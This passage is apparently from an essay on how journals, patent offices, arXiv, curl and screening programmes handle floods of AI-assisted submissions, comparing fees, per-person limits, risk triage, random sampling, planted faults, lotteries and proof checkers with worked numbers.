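They tested this on a reform at the European Research Council, which began to divide its budget among all fields in proportion to the applications each received. Previously it had done so only within three broad groups of fields. They estimated the noise in each field from reviewers' grades at the Research Council of Norway. One standard deviation more noise raised a field's applications and its budget share by about 0.4 standard deviations each. Because the noise estimates come from a different funder, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

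A patent office has no fixed number of patents to give out. If its standard for approval stays the same, and luck is as likely to help as to hurt, noise in its reviews attracts applicants only when applying costs less than half of what success is worth. People who apply with a 10 percent chance of success expect to fall short, so luck mostly helps them, while people who apply only when they are 90 percent sure have more to lose from it. AI lowers the cost of applying, which makes it more likely that noise will attract applications.

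If the extra submissions then make review even noisier, they create a feedback loop. Adda and Ottaviani's model does not include this step, and the evidence for it is mixed. Patent examiners grant more when they have less time, but decisions at NeurIPS did not become less consistent as submissions grew fivefold.

An invented example shows how the loop could work at a journal where acceptance is worth $1,000 to an author.

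| | Strong papers | Middling papers | Weak papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number written | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Chance of acceptance, careful review | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of acceptance, hurried review | 70% | 35% | 20% |

Suppose authors could submit 1,000 papers to a journal, half of them weak, and each paper costs $100 to prepare. Under careful review, a weak paper earns its author $50 on average, so the journal receives only the 500 stronger papers. If AI then cuts the cost to $20, authors submit all 1,000. If reviewers start to hurry, the average return on a weak paper rises to $200.

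A $40 submission fee at the start would have kept the weak papers out, because each would have cost $60 to submit and brought in $50. Once review has become hurried, the fee has to exceed $180 to have the same effect. The journal could lower it to $40 once the weak papers were gone and reviewers had slowed down. Limits can therefore be milder if they are imposed before review deteriorates. The example assumes that authors know how good their papers are, and a fee will do less to deter those who overrate their work.

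Institutions have other ways to raise the cost of submitting, or to refuse some submissions outright.

| Device | Cost to the submitter | What it spares reviewers | How people get round it | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Money | Submissions of little value to the sender | Packing more into each one | People with little money |
| Deposit, forfeited if the work is very poor | Money at risk | Submissions likely to fail | Making poor work look passable | People who cannot spare the cash |
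| Limit per person | Choosing what to send, or waiting | The excess from the busiest submitters | Co-authors, extra accounts | Honest prolific authors |
| Verified identity or endorsement | Paperwork, or finding a sponsor | Mass submission from throwaway accounts | Borrowed identities, careless sponsors | Newcomers and outsiders |
| Refusal without full review | A wasted submission | Most of the time a review takes | Sending it again elsewhere | Authors of good work that looks poor at a glance |

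### Fees, deposits and a failed cap on claims

A fee can reduce submissions and pay for more reviewers. Patent offices charge for some features that make an application slow to examine. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth, according to Naito, and the US office charges for claims beyond twenty.

Applicants adapted to the European fees. After new charges for extra claims took effect in 2008, the number of claims fell, but the breadth of protection applicants obtained did not. Patent attorneys advise clients to merge claims to avoid the fees. Examiners probably save some time on applications with fewer claims, but they save less if each claim contains more. Specifications, which cost applicants little or nothing to lengthen, have grown longer for two decades.

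A deposit that the journal returns unless a paper is very poor would cost authors with good papers less than a fee does. If careful reviewers withheld a $100 deposit on 60 percent of weak papers and 2 percent of strong ones, the average cost would be $60 for a weak paper and $2 for a strong one. In the example above, that is enough to keep the weak papers out. But the deposit depends on reviewers' judgement, which gets worse when they are overloaded. If hurried reviewers withheld it on only 30 percent of weak papers, submitting one would cost $50 in all and bring in $200.

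In 2007 the US patent office tried to limit both repeat filings and the number of claims. Its rules allowed an applicant five independent claims (claims that don't refer to another claim), 25 claims in total and two continuations. Applicants who wanted more claims would have had to search the prior art and explain why their invention was patentable despite it, which would have moved part of the examiner's work to them. Applicants sued before the rules took effect. In *Tafas v. Doll* (2009), a panel of the Federal Circuit held that the limit on continuations conflicted with the patent statute, but treated the limit on claims as a procedural rule that the office had the power to make. The office rescinded all the rules later that year, before the full court could rehear the case, so it is unknown whether they would have improved examination.

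### Two papers a month

The preprint server arXiv could act faster, because researchers have no legal right to post there. About 300 volunteer moderators check that papers meet minimum standards (Cutts, 2026, *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*). In September 2026 they and arXiv's staff received 40,363 submissions, twice as many as two years earlier. That is about 135 per moderator if shared evenly. The submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*).

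ArXiv had already tightened its rules several times. In 2025 it stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address had previously been enough (Gault, 2026). Endorsements take no moderator time, but they are harder to get for researchers who know nobody in the field.

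In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that do not exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). A ban works like a deposit, except that authors stake a year's access instead of money. Its deterrent effect depends on how likely they are to be caught, and research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban at scale. Software could help detect invented references. Checking a month's submissions would cost less than $2,000 at the four cents a paper that Russinovich and colleagues spent, though somebody would still have to confirm each case before banning anyone.

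On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month, with at most three under consideration at once. Boboris describes this as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon. Large collaborations can therefore avoid the limit by taking turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

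Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent. One month is too short to judge the policy, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

A limit of two submissions per person a month could easily leave the total unchanged. About 20,000 people could have produced all of September's submissions without anyone exceeding it. A scientist who uses AI to write six papers a year instead of four is still far below the 24 a year that the rule allows. If most of the growth comes from many people each writing a little more, as Kusumegi and colleagues' figures suggest for the years to 2024, the limit will do little to stop it.

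The limit works better when a few people submit many papers each. Suppose 15,000 people submit one paper each and 500 submit ten each, for a total of 20,000. A limit of two removes 4,000 papers, a fifth of the total, and affects only 3 percent of submitters. This is closer to the problem arXiv set out to solve. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time with poor papers, which could delay other authors' papers by days or weeks. The length of those delays would be a better test of the policy than the number of submissions.

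The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, introduced a similar limit in September 2025, after some researchers had used AI tools to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Each researcher may now submit up to six a year. An application led by several people counts towards the limit of each of them, so they cannot get round it by taking turns. Few researchers had submitted more than six in a year, so the NIH limit also prevents extreme cases more than it reduces the total.

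### What happened when curl stopped paying

In January 2026, the curl project tried to reduce the incentive to submit reports by no longer paying for those that described real security flaws. The share of reports that did so had fallen from over 15 percent to under 5 percent, according to the Russian-language news report *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). The team therefore had to read more than 20 reports, on average, to find one real flaw. The team said the payments gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

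Fabricated reports became rare over the following months, but the total number of reports kept rising. AI models improved at the same time, so ending the payments may have contributed little to the improvement in quality. In terms of Adda and Ottaviani's condition, curl lowered v while AI lowered c and raised the chance of being right.

The project also switched from taking reports on the reporting platform HackerOne to taking them on GitHub, where it keeps its code, and switched back on March 1. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the first move had been a mistake.

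Throughout July, the team refused all vulnerability reports so that its members could rest, and asked researchers to hold their findings until August. Stenberg acknowledged that attackers would probably continue working during the break. The pause gave the maintainers time off, but the flaws remained in the code for them to fix when they returned.

In October curl adopted two more limits. Contributors may now have only two proposed code changes open at a time, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that since October 26, people have had to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, leaving only the serious ones in the private queue. Based on a quick look, over 90 percent of the reports in recent years were below high severity, so this removes most of the private work and lets outsiders help with the public reports. However,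 attackers can also read about a flaw before anyone has fixed it, including one whose severity the reporter underestimated. Researchers who are unsure how severe a flaw is can still report it privately and ask.

Turning away a sound report can leave a software project's users exposed, which is a more serious harm than the delay a preprint server causes by turning away a sound paper. Stenberg also doubts that refusing reports would keep them away for long. In November, 45 reports arrived from Anthropic's scanner, and Stenberg writes that other people with similar tools would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately.

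### Flow-by-Flow

Limits on the number of submissions give people a reason to put more into each one, so the volume V stays constant while the review load per item, L, rises. Naito's Flow-by-Flow proposal is meant to prevent this without anyone having to judge a submission's content.

Software first counts features that make a submission slow to review, such as a patent application's claims, pages and cited documents. It divides each count by the median for that field in a fixed period, ideally before AI writing became common, so that a general rise in length doesn't raise the benchmark. The score is

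S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

where each x is a count divided by its median and each w is a weight. With all weights at 1, an application with twice the usual claims, pages and citations scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the usual claims and a fifth of the usual pages and citations scores 10. Without the "max", that second application would score only 0.4, because its short text would hide its enormous list of claims.

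The second part caps the total hours reviewers spend, for instance at 100 hours a week for a group of examiners. Unfinished work waits until the following week, so when a submission takes a lot of time, reviewers make fewer decisions that week instead of reviewing less thoroughly. This holds even if the score is badly wrong.

Submissions that score above a threshold, or exceed the sender's allowance, take a slower path. Naito sets four requirements for it: nobody judges the content, it uses no reviewer time, the sender must supply the time of a person whose identity has been checked, and that time counts toward only one submission. For example, the sender could wait in an office, showing identification at the start and end. If the basic wait is two hours, a submission that scores eight times the threshold requires 16 hours. An AI system can produce 100,000 drafts quickly, but submitting them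 all by this path would take 100,000 separate waits.

Waiting would mainly stop submissions that are each worth little. If time costs $30 an hour, a two-hour wait adds $60, enough to deter someone who expects to gain $50 from each filing. To deter an application worth $10,000 that scores twice the threshold, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours. A company with valuable applications would hire people to wait. Naito offers the waiting room only as proof that something can meet all four requirements, and does not recommend it.

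In Naito's simulation, Flow-by-Flow delays when capacity runs out by a median of three years, from year five to year eight, and does better than hiring and training alone in 91 percent of the 100,000 runs. The score's effect is an assumption, like the simulation's other inputs, because nobody has tried the system or tested the score against real review times.

The gain depends on how quickly people learn to get round the score. If its effect wears off within about six years, Flow-by-Flow beats hiring in fewer than half of the runs. Naito concedes that applicants might need only one or two years, because a language model can already shorten a text to fit a page limit without losing its substance. The score would then contribute little, and the protection would come from the cap on hours and the limit per person. In the simulation, a limit on the number of submissions is enough to keep the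 load within capacity for 30 years, provided that submissions do not take more work to review. But Naito assumes that this limit keeps volume from ever more than doubling, which arXiv's rule does not guarantee.

A cap on hours also does not reduce demand. If submissions double every two years, as they recently did at arXiv, and capacity stays the same, an office that can review everything today could review half after two years and about 3 percent after ten. It would have to let the queue grow or turn the rest away.

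### Who loses, and what limits protect

The most obvious objection to a submission limit is that it delays honest authors who write a lot. Some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were good explanations for their output. ArXiv's rule has less effect on members of large groups, whose co-authors can submit for them, than on someone who works alone and finishes three papers in a month. That person has to wait up to a few weeks, and a rival may publish first. Dietterich replies that without a limit, careful authors still have to wait behind other people's poor papers.

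Cutts suggests that the delay may even be good for science. When she wrote to pen pals through an app that deliberately delivers letters slowly, she found that she took more care to say something worth waiting for. Her experience is slim evidence about science, but arXiv's rule creates a similar incentive. Rejected papers count toward the limit of two a month, so an author with five drafts has a reason to submit the best two.

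Fees fall hardest on people with little money. Naito prefers requiring people to spend time rather than money because everyone has the same number of hours, but admits that waiting is also harder for people who are disabled, live far from an office or cannot afford to miss work. Waivers would help if each person could use only a few. Without that cap, a company could recruit people who qualify. A limit on submissions per person needs no waivers for the poor, which is a strong reason to try it before a fee.

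Delaying review can also amount to denying it. Naito would exempt urgent cases and record the legal date of every submission on arrival, so that a patent applicant would keep priority over later inventors. This would not help a small company that needs a granted patent to raise money. Naito also argues that overloaded institutions already ration review through long queues or careless decisions, and that people can at least challenge open rules. This argument is persuasive for journals and patent offices, but less so for courts, where people have a right to be heard, and for security reports, because attackers can exploit a flaw while the report waits.

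A limit can preserve the time reviewers spend on each submission they admit. Suppose an office receives 16,000 applications and can examine 8,000 at 20 hours each. If it admits half and leaves the rest unexamined, each admitted application still gets 20 hours, and there is no reason to expect examiners to catch a smaller share of the faulty ones among them.

The office cannot tell from the 20 hours whether it admitted the right half. A lottery turns away good and bad applications in equal proportion. A fee favours applicants who expect to gain the most, who may be the richest or the most confident. Under a limit per person, a weak researcher's best two papers take as many places as an excellent researcher's. In each case, the office's quality figures could look good even if it turned away strong applications, because the figures cover only the applications it examined. To find out what it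 lost, the office would have to examine some of those it turned away.

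## Ranking by risk and sampling the rest

An institution that cannot review every submission properly has to choose which ones its reviewers spend time on. The usual method is to score each submission using a quick measure, such as a program's estimate of how likely it is to be faulty, and have people review the highest-scoring ones.

Suppose 10,000 submissions arrive, 500 are faulty, and reviewers have time for 1,000. For simplicity, assume that they catch every faulty submission they read.

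| How the institution chooses 1,000 to review | Faulty submissions caught | Faulty share of the 9,000 nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 5.0% |
| By a score that puts 80% of the faulty ones in the top tenth | 400 | 1.1% |
| By the same score after submitters learn it, with only 30% in the top tenth | 150 | 3.9% |

The institution would need eight times as many reviewers to catch 400 faulty submissions if it chose what to review at random. A good risk score also raises the share of faulty submissions in what reviewers read from 5 percent to 40 percent, and reviewers miss fewer faults when they expect to find them. But they catch none of the faults in submissions that the score wrongly rates as low risk.

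### Breast screening in Sweden

A large randomised trial in breast screening has tested triage by score. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

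In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or lower, and two read each of the 7.2 percent that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were supposed to display only after finishing their own reading. Radiologists could see the scores, and they decided which women to call back for further tests.

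| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent less reading and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They found 5.5 cancers per thousand readings, compared with 2.4 under double reading.

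The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval is below 1.20, the highest ratio the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate, so they could conclude that AI support was not meaningfully worse. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12 percent reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

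Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. The other 65 may be tumours that double reading would have found years later, in which case the women probably benefited. Some might also never have caused harm, so treating them did no good. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, and most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. Later screening rounds should help settle the question.

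The trial tested triage and the marks on the images together. Triage reduced the work, but the marks may explain much of the increase in cancers found. Hernström and colleagues also hoped that a high score would make radiologists less likely to miss a cancer and that a low score would make them less likely to raise a false alarm. Radiologists still used their own judgment. They were supposed to call back every woman in roughly the riskiest 1 percent unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back 38.9 percent of that group.

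A score can increase the total number of faults found while making one kind easier to miss. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, but an institution should look for such differences before relying on a score.

MASAI used one AI system in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists. A review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, compares it with two other prospective studies. In one, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and cancer detection was about 4 percent higher, enough to show that it was no worse than with two radiologists. In the other, a Korean programme where a single radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection by 13.8 percent. The review advises against averaging the three results because the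 studies were designed to answer different questions.

Every scan in MASAI still received at least one reading by a radiologist, so the trial supports giving low-risk submissions less attention but does not show that an institution can safely skip reviewing them.

### Applicants who avoid the extra check

People can change their submissions to get a lower risk score, which does not happen with tumours. The US patent office faced this problem with patents on methods of doing business, many of which critics considered obvious. In the 2000s it introduced a "second pair of eyes" review that used class 705, its main category for such methods, as a crude risk score. A second examiner had to confirm any decision to grant a patent in that class.

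Granting a patent is normally less work than refusing it, but this review reversed that incentive by requiring an examiner who wanted to grant one to also satisfy a colleague. IPWatchdog's *Business Methods by the Numbers* (2012) found that grant rates in the units handling these applications ranged from about 4 percent to over 40 percent. The low rates could mean that examiners were stopping bad patents, or that they were refusing good ones to avoid the extra step.

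The rule also gave applicants a reason to stay out of class 705. A bank with a new way of pricing loans could describe it as a computer system for processing financial data and hope that the office would classify it elsewhere. John Allison and Starling Hunter raised this problem in a 2006 article on improving patent quality one technology at a time. They describe class 705 as the "greatest single concentration" of business-method patents (quoted in Duffy 2011, *Why Business Methods Patents*), so a check on that class alone would miss some even if nobody tried to avoid it. The number of applicants who avoided the class is hard to establish, because a successfully disguised application looks like any other.

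Business methods may also have been the wrong target. Allison and Tiller (2003) compared patents on Internet business methods with patents in general and in fourteen fields. The Internet patents were no worse than average, and possibly better, on several indirect measures of quality. If the same was true of class 705 as a whole, the second examiners could have done as much good checking patents chosen at random.

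### When effort stops being a signal

Some signals work because only a serious submitter will make the effort they require. An applicant who has read the job advertisement and can do the work will find it easier to write a letter about that job than someone who applies for everything.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They collected 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. A language model scored how closely each application addressed the job. Before ChatGPT appeared, raising this score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. From late March 2024, the same increase helped only as much as asking for about $15 less.

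Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on an application generally wrote a more tailored one, but among applications written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63 over the same period. Judging by their clicks, employers considered about 17 of them, up from 12. So they considered a smaller share of the applications just as the text became less useful for deciding which ones deserved attention.

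Galdin and Silbert estimated the possible harm by simulating a market in which written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The model was fitted to data from before ChatGPT, so these figures don't measure an actual change in who got hired.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used data from the same website in *Signaling in the Age of AI* and found that the correlation between tailored letters and employers' replies fell by 52 percent after the AI tool arrived, while employers paid more attention to workers' past jobs. A work history is harder to fake, but newcomers don't have one. Work history may also be a weak substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers could see, such as reputation on the site, explained only about 3 percent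 of the differences in ability.

Institutions can slow this decline by keeping a score secret or changing it often, but people cannot challenge a secret score if they don't know what went into it. A better remedy is to use signals that remain hard to fake even when text is easy to produce, such as whether a program works.

### Letting a model decide when to ask

In a method called learning to defer, a model decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. The simplest version passes on every case the model is unsure about. A better version also considers whether a person would do any better, and defers when

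(model's chance of error − person's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of the person's time

Suppose an error costs $1,000, a human review costs $100, and the model has a 20 percent chance of being wrong about each of two submissions. Human reviewers get submissions like the first wrong 5 percent of the time, so spending $100 on a review would prevent $150 of expected harm. They get submissions like the second wrong 25 percent of the time, so a review would make an error more likely. The model should send only the first submission to a reviewer, although it is equally unsure about both.

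This works only if the model accurately estimates its own errors on new submissions, the institution has good records of how often reviewers make mistakes on each kind of case, and reviewers stay as accurate as they were when it collected those records. If overload raises their error rate on the first kind of case from 5 to 15 percent, the benefit of a review falls to $50, half its cost. A model trained on the old records would keep sending them cases and make the overload worse. To prevent this, the institution could limit the hours of work the model can send to reviewers and regularly update their error rates.

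Submitters can exploit the method too, because a faulty submission that makes the model confident never reaches a person. Human reviewers may also add little if they see the system's answer, because they can rely on it too much, as people did in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments.

### Authors who rank their own papers

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers do not, but have an obvious reason to exaggerate. The statistician Weijie Su proposed a way round this in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021). An author with several submissions puts them in order of quality, so praising one paper means placing it above another of their own. A procedure called the isotonic mechanism then changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to fit that order. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the original scores, it finds new scores r₁, r₂ and so on that minimise

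(y₁ − r₁)² + (y₂ − r₂)² + …

while following the author's ranking. Suppose four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author considers the third better than the second. The mechanism gives both of them the average of 7 and 4, so the scores become 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this at ICML, one of the largest AI conferences. They collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 submissions. For each paper, they picked one reviewer's score at random, adjusted it with the mechanism, and compared it with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjusted scores were closer to that average than the original scores were, with a mean squared error 19 to 23 percent lower, depending on how the method combined rankings from co-authors.

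Some of that gain could come from averaging alone. When reviewers' scores are very noisy, moving two of them closer together often brings both closer to the truth, even if the author's order is no better than a guess. Judged by reviewers' scores, the rankings contained some information, but not a lot. Authors' favourite papers scored 4.80 on average and their least favourite 4.50, and for 42 percent of authors the least favourite scored at least as well as the favourite. The rankings looked more informative when judged by citations. Authors' top-ranked papers received about twice as many citations as their bottom-ranked ones over 16 months, according to Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*.

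The rankings had no effect on decisions in 2023, so authors had nothing to gain by lying. Su proved that honesty is an author's best policy under certain conditions, including that each additional point of score is worth at least as much to the author as the one before. That condition fails when authors mainly want to get as many papers as possible over a threshold. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives an example with three papers of quality 2, −1 and −1, at a conference that accepts anything scoring 0 or more. An honest author gets one paper accepted, but an author who ranks the best paper last makes the mechanism average all three scores to 0, so all three are accepted.

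ICML therefore used the rankings more cautiously in 2026. If the adjusted score differed greatly from the original, the system flagged the paper to the area chair, the senior reviewer responsible for it, who could recruit another reviewer or take a second look. The area chair didn't learn whether the author thought the paper was better or worse than its reviews suggested. An author who wants a paper accepted gains less from manipulating this flag than from manipulating the score.

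The method doesn't help authors with a single paper, who were about three-quarters of all authors in 2023. However, 77 percent of papers had at least one author with several submissions. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) points out that the rankings also cannot correct for reviewers in one research area grading more harshly than those in another.

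In *Rejoinder* (2026), Su, Zhang and colleagues discuss a concern that authors might submit extra low-effort papers just to influence the ranking. AI makes such papers easy to produce, so a method meant to direct scarce reviewing time could increase the number of papers to review. In 2026, ICML ran a randomised experiment on the use of rankings, which should provide better evidence than the 2023 survey.

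### Checking a random sample

Submitters cannot learn to avoid a check that picks submissions at random. If a share *p* of submissions is faulty and reviewers check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one faulty submission is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of submissions are faulty, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty submission. If the reviewer finds none, the fault rate is probably below 1 percent.

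| Fault rate | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the fault rate and hardly on the number of submissions. An institution with ten million submissions doesn't need a larger sample than one with 100,000, so sampling is one of the few forms of human review that can keep up with the volume of submissions AI produces.

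The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every fault in the sample. If they notice 70 percent, the chance of finding at least one fault in 300 checks falls to 88 percent, and they need about 430 checks to get back to 95 percent. Sampled submissions therefore need careful review, even if the rest get little or none.

Sampling is a poor way to stop a single disaster. If one of 10,000 submissions is catastrophic, 300 random checks have only a 3 percent chance of including it. For a 95 percent chance of catching it, reviewers would have to check 9,500.

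Random checks can still deter people who submit often. If an institution checks 3 percent of submissions, someone who sends in 100 faulty ones has a 95 percent chance of being caught at least once. The penalty has to be large, because each fault is unlikely to be found. If a faulty submission is worth $100 when it gets through, the penalty must exceed about $3,200 for the submitter to lose money on average. Random checks don't deter an attacker who needs to succeed only once and doesn't expect to come back.

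A random sample can also reveal when a risk score has stopped working. In the example at the start of this section, the reviewers could use 200 of their 1,000 checks on randomly chosen submissions with low scores. They should find about two faulty ones while the score works, and about eight once submitters have learned to beat it. The same 200 checks could have caught up to 80 faulty submissions among those with high scores. But without the random sample, the institution would see only that its reviewers were finding fewer faults, and might conclude that submissions had improved.

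### Planting known faults

Random checks cannot reveal faults that reviewers fail to recognise. An institution can measure what share of faults its reviewers catch by planting known ones among the submissions. Evans and colleagues did this with radiologists, inserting mammograms with known cancers into their ordinary work.

Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted faults, or 70 percent, and also find 140 real ones. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 140 / 0.7 = 200 real faults, and the reviewers missed about 60. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 81 percent. The reviewers could therefore have missed as few as 30 real faults or as many as 110.

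Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones, because they are limited to faults someone could think of. An old bug that once got past several reviewers makes a better test than an invented one, as long as the reviewers don't remember it. The institution must keep a record of every planted fault and remove the ones nobody catches, or the test will introduce faults into accepted work.

Planting faults takes up review capacity, but it can show managers whether a rise in output has lowered quality. If a team doubles its decisions per week and its detection rate on planted faults falls from 90 to 70 percent, its managers will learn of the drop within weeks instead of waiting years for court rulings or accidents to reveal it.

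### Drawing lots

Reviewers spend a lot of time on submissions that are hard to rank against each other. The disagreements between NeurIPS committees suggest that luck already partly decides the outcome for many borderline papers. A conference or research funder could draw lots among borderline submissions instead.

Suppose 1,000 papers are submitted for 250 places. Reviewers quickly agree to accept 150 and reject 600, which leaves 250 papers for the last 100 places. If settling each one would take another three hours of discussion, choosing among them by lottery would save 750 hours. A lottery also prevents reviewers from using the author's reputation to break a tie.

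The organisers have to include enough papers in the draw to avoid wasting time on meaningless distinctions, but not so many that they turn away papers that are clearly better. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates how noisy reviews are by simulating two committees with scores from ICLR, another large AI conference. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement matched the 23 percent that NeurIPS measured in 2021. A conference could use such an estimate to set the limits of its lottery without setting up a second committee.

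Lotteries could also attract weaker submissions. Adda and Ottaviani's model of research grants predicts that people apply more when luck matters more, so only submissions that have passed a real review should enter the draw. Lotteries don't suit patents and security reports, where an institution has no fixed number of places to fill and should reject a faulty submission however many others it receives.

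### Waiting for someone to object

An institution can also start with a quick review and save the thorough one for contested cases. *What to Do about Bad Patents* argues that the patent office cannot tell in advance which few applications will matter economically, so it gives all of them the same brief examination. Competitors often find out later which ones matter, when a patent gets in their way.

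Anyone can file an opposition at the European Patent Office within nine months of a patent's grant. In the United States, a challenger can ask the patent office's trial board for an inter partes review of a granted patent, which reconsiders whether the invention was new and non-obvious in light of earlier patents and publications. The board takes a case only if the challenger is reasonably likely to defeat at least one claim, so the procedure includes its own triage step. *Can the Patent Office be fixed?* (Lemley, 2011) lists opposition among the reforms that might work, along with a second reviewer and more thorough review for selected applications.

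The time saved can be large even if contested cases take much longer. Giving 10,000 patents 20 more hours each would take 200,000 hours. If competitors contest 2 percent of them and each dispute takes 500 hours, the total is 100,000 hours, and the challengers do much of the work. Lemley's case for rational ignorance uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness, which is that challengers often have too little incentive to fight a bad patent.

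A brief first review should also carry less weight in a later dispute. US courts presume that a granted patent is valid and require strong evidence to overturn it. *What to Do about Bad Patents* proposes weakening that presumption. If it stays as strong as it is, challengers have to overcome a decision that the patent office never had time to make properly.

Waiting for objections works only if people can find the fault and undo the damage. Canceling a drug patent in court doesn't repay the patients who overpaid while it was in force. A software team can reverse a faulty code change the next day if somebody notices it, but it cannot take back customer data that the change exposed. If an AI agent asks to delete the only copy of a database, a person should review the request first, even if its risk score is low.

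## Proof checkers, automated tests and AI reviewers

A computer can check a submission without taking any reviewer time, but a person usually has to read something before relying on the result. How much they have to read depends on what the check guarantees. The table lists the checks from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What a person must still read |
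|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | An exact statement and a proof, both written as code | Confirmation that the proof is valid, or an error | The statement and its definitions |
| Automated test | A program and the results it should give | Pass or fail for each case tried | The failures, and whether the tests cover what matters |
| Reference or data check | Citations, averages, totals | A list of items that don't match | Each mismatch, and whether a real source supports the claim |
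| AI reviewer | The whole submission | A written opinion | The opinion, and a sample of the work it passed |

### Proofs that a computer checks

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician writes a theorem and its proof as computer code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the ones before it. It checks the ten-thousandth proof as thoroughly as the first, so this part of the review doesn't get worse as volume grows.

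On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If each manuscript took 20 hours to review by hand, reviewing them all would take nine people a year. Hard mathematics can take far longer to check, and experts needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

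OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with Lean code, although about 45 percent of the papers did, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had warned readers that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

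Proof checking also stays reliable when an AI system makes thousands of attempts. An AI judge that picks the best of 1,000 answers tends to pick one it has overrated, but a proof checker's kernel doesn't make random errors, so it rejects a false proof no matter how many variants someone submits. The exception is a bug in the kernel, which a system could find by trying enough variants. Lean has had at least one such bug. de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that users can export a proof and check it with separate software, which takes computer time but hardly any reviewer time.

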